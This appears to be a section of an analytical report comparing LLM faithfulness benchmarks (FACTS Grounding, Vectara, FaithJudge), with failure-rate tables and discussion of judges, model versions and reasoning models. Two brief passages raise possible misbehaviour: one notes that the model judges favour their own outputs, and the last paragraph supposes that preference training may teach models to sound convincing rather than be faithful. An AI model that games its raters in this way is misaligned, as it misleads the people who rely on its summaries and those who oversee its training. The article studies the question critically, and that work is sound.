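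The FACTS score averages the verdicts of two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Cheng and colleagues compared these judges with people on 320 responses, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on grounding 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 76 per cent. People had accepted 79 per cent of the responses, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often, though it would never have found an error. The published figures imply that GPT-5 rejected 115 of the responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75, compared with 68 for the human raters. FACTS scores may therefore understate how faithful people would find the models. Both judges are also ranked on the leaderboard, and models tend to rate their own outputs more highly.

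Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, launched a harder version of its leaderboard in late 2025. Models summarize more than 7,700 articles, and Vectara's commercial detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.5 counted as hallucinations. Refusals do not count, so the company also reports how often each model answered. Vectara publishes the average length of the summaries but did not mention any measure of copying in its announcement, so a low hallucination rate could come from careful rewording or from copying sentences.

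A third set of figures comes from FaithJudge, a language-model judge that receives examples of human-annotated summaries. The FaithJudge paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), examines problems with Vectara's older leaderboard and reports that models still often add unsupported information even when they have a source. The table combines FaithJudge rates from *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) with results from the other two tests. All figures are failure rates in percent, so lower is better.

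| Model | FACTS Grounding | Vectara | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | – | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1 | – | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0 | 13.6 | – |
| GPT-5 | 30.4 | over 10 | – |
| Grok 4 | 45.3 | over 10 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4 | – | 11.9 |

Scores can be compared within a column but not between columns. GPT-4.1 failed FACTS more than four times as often as it failed FaithJudge, because the tasks, judges and rules differ. Scores can also differ between versions of the same test. According to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8 per cent on FACTS, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 per cent with the December 2025 judges. The two versions of FACTS use the same prompts, so most of the drop probably comes from the change of judges.

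Older human studies are not a good baseline either. Of the 64 human evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed, 27 did not report how well the annotators agreed, and for 11 of the papers it was unclear what the annotators had checked the output against.

The safest way to see whether faithfulness is improving is to compare successive models on the same version of one test. On FACTS Grounding, Claude Opus rose from 54.8 to 62.1 per cent between versions 4.1 and 4.5. Gemini Pro fell from 74.2 to 69.0 between versions 2.5 and 3, although Gemini 3 Pro did much better at answering questions from memory. OpenAI's models rose from 45.6 for GPT-4.1 to 69.6 for GPT-5, then fell to 50.0 for GPT-5.1. Margins of error are about two or three points, so most of these changes are real on this test, but they don't form a steady trend.

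However, better models were not generally less faithful. Across the 15 models on the leaderboard, scores for grounding and for answering from memory correlate positively, at about 0.33. With so few models, this could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that knowing more makes a model worse at keeping to a document. Newer models have since replaced these. None of the three tests measures fluency, so they can show that fluent models still make unsupported claims but can't show that fluency is the cause.

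### Reasoning and preference training

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Vectara found hallucination rates above 10 per cent for several of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 per cent. Vectara instructs models not to infer anything, so a reasoning model that draws a sensible conclusion from an article may be penalised for it.

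In the other tests, reasoning models are not consistently less faithful. FaithJudge found lower hallucination rates for the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7 per cent) and DeepSeek-R1 (9.8 per cent) than for GPT-4o (15.9 per cent), which is not a reasoning model. On FACTS Grounding, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 36.2 per cent, below GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 scored far above both. The models also differ in training data and probably in how much they copy, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

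Preference training rewards a model for responses that people rate highly, so it would encourage faithfulness if raters checked each summary against its article. But if raters overlook errors in assertive text, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did, training on their ratings could make summaries more convincing without making them more faithful. The leaderboards can't show which effect occurs, because they test finished models after many kinds of training. A better experiment would test the same model before and after preference training and, as Ladhak and colleagues did, compare its summaries at equal levels of copying.
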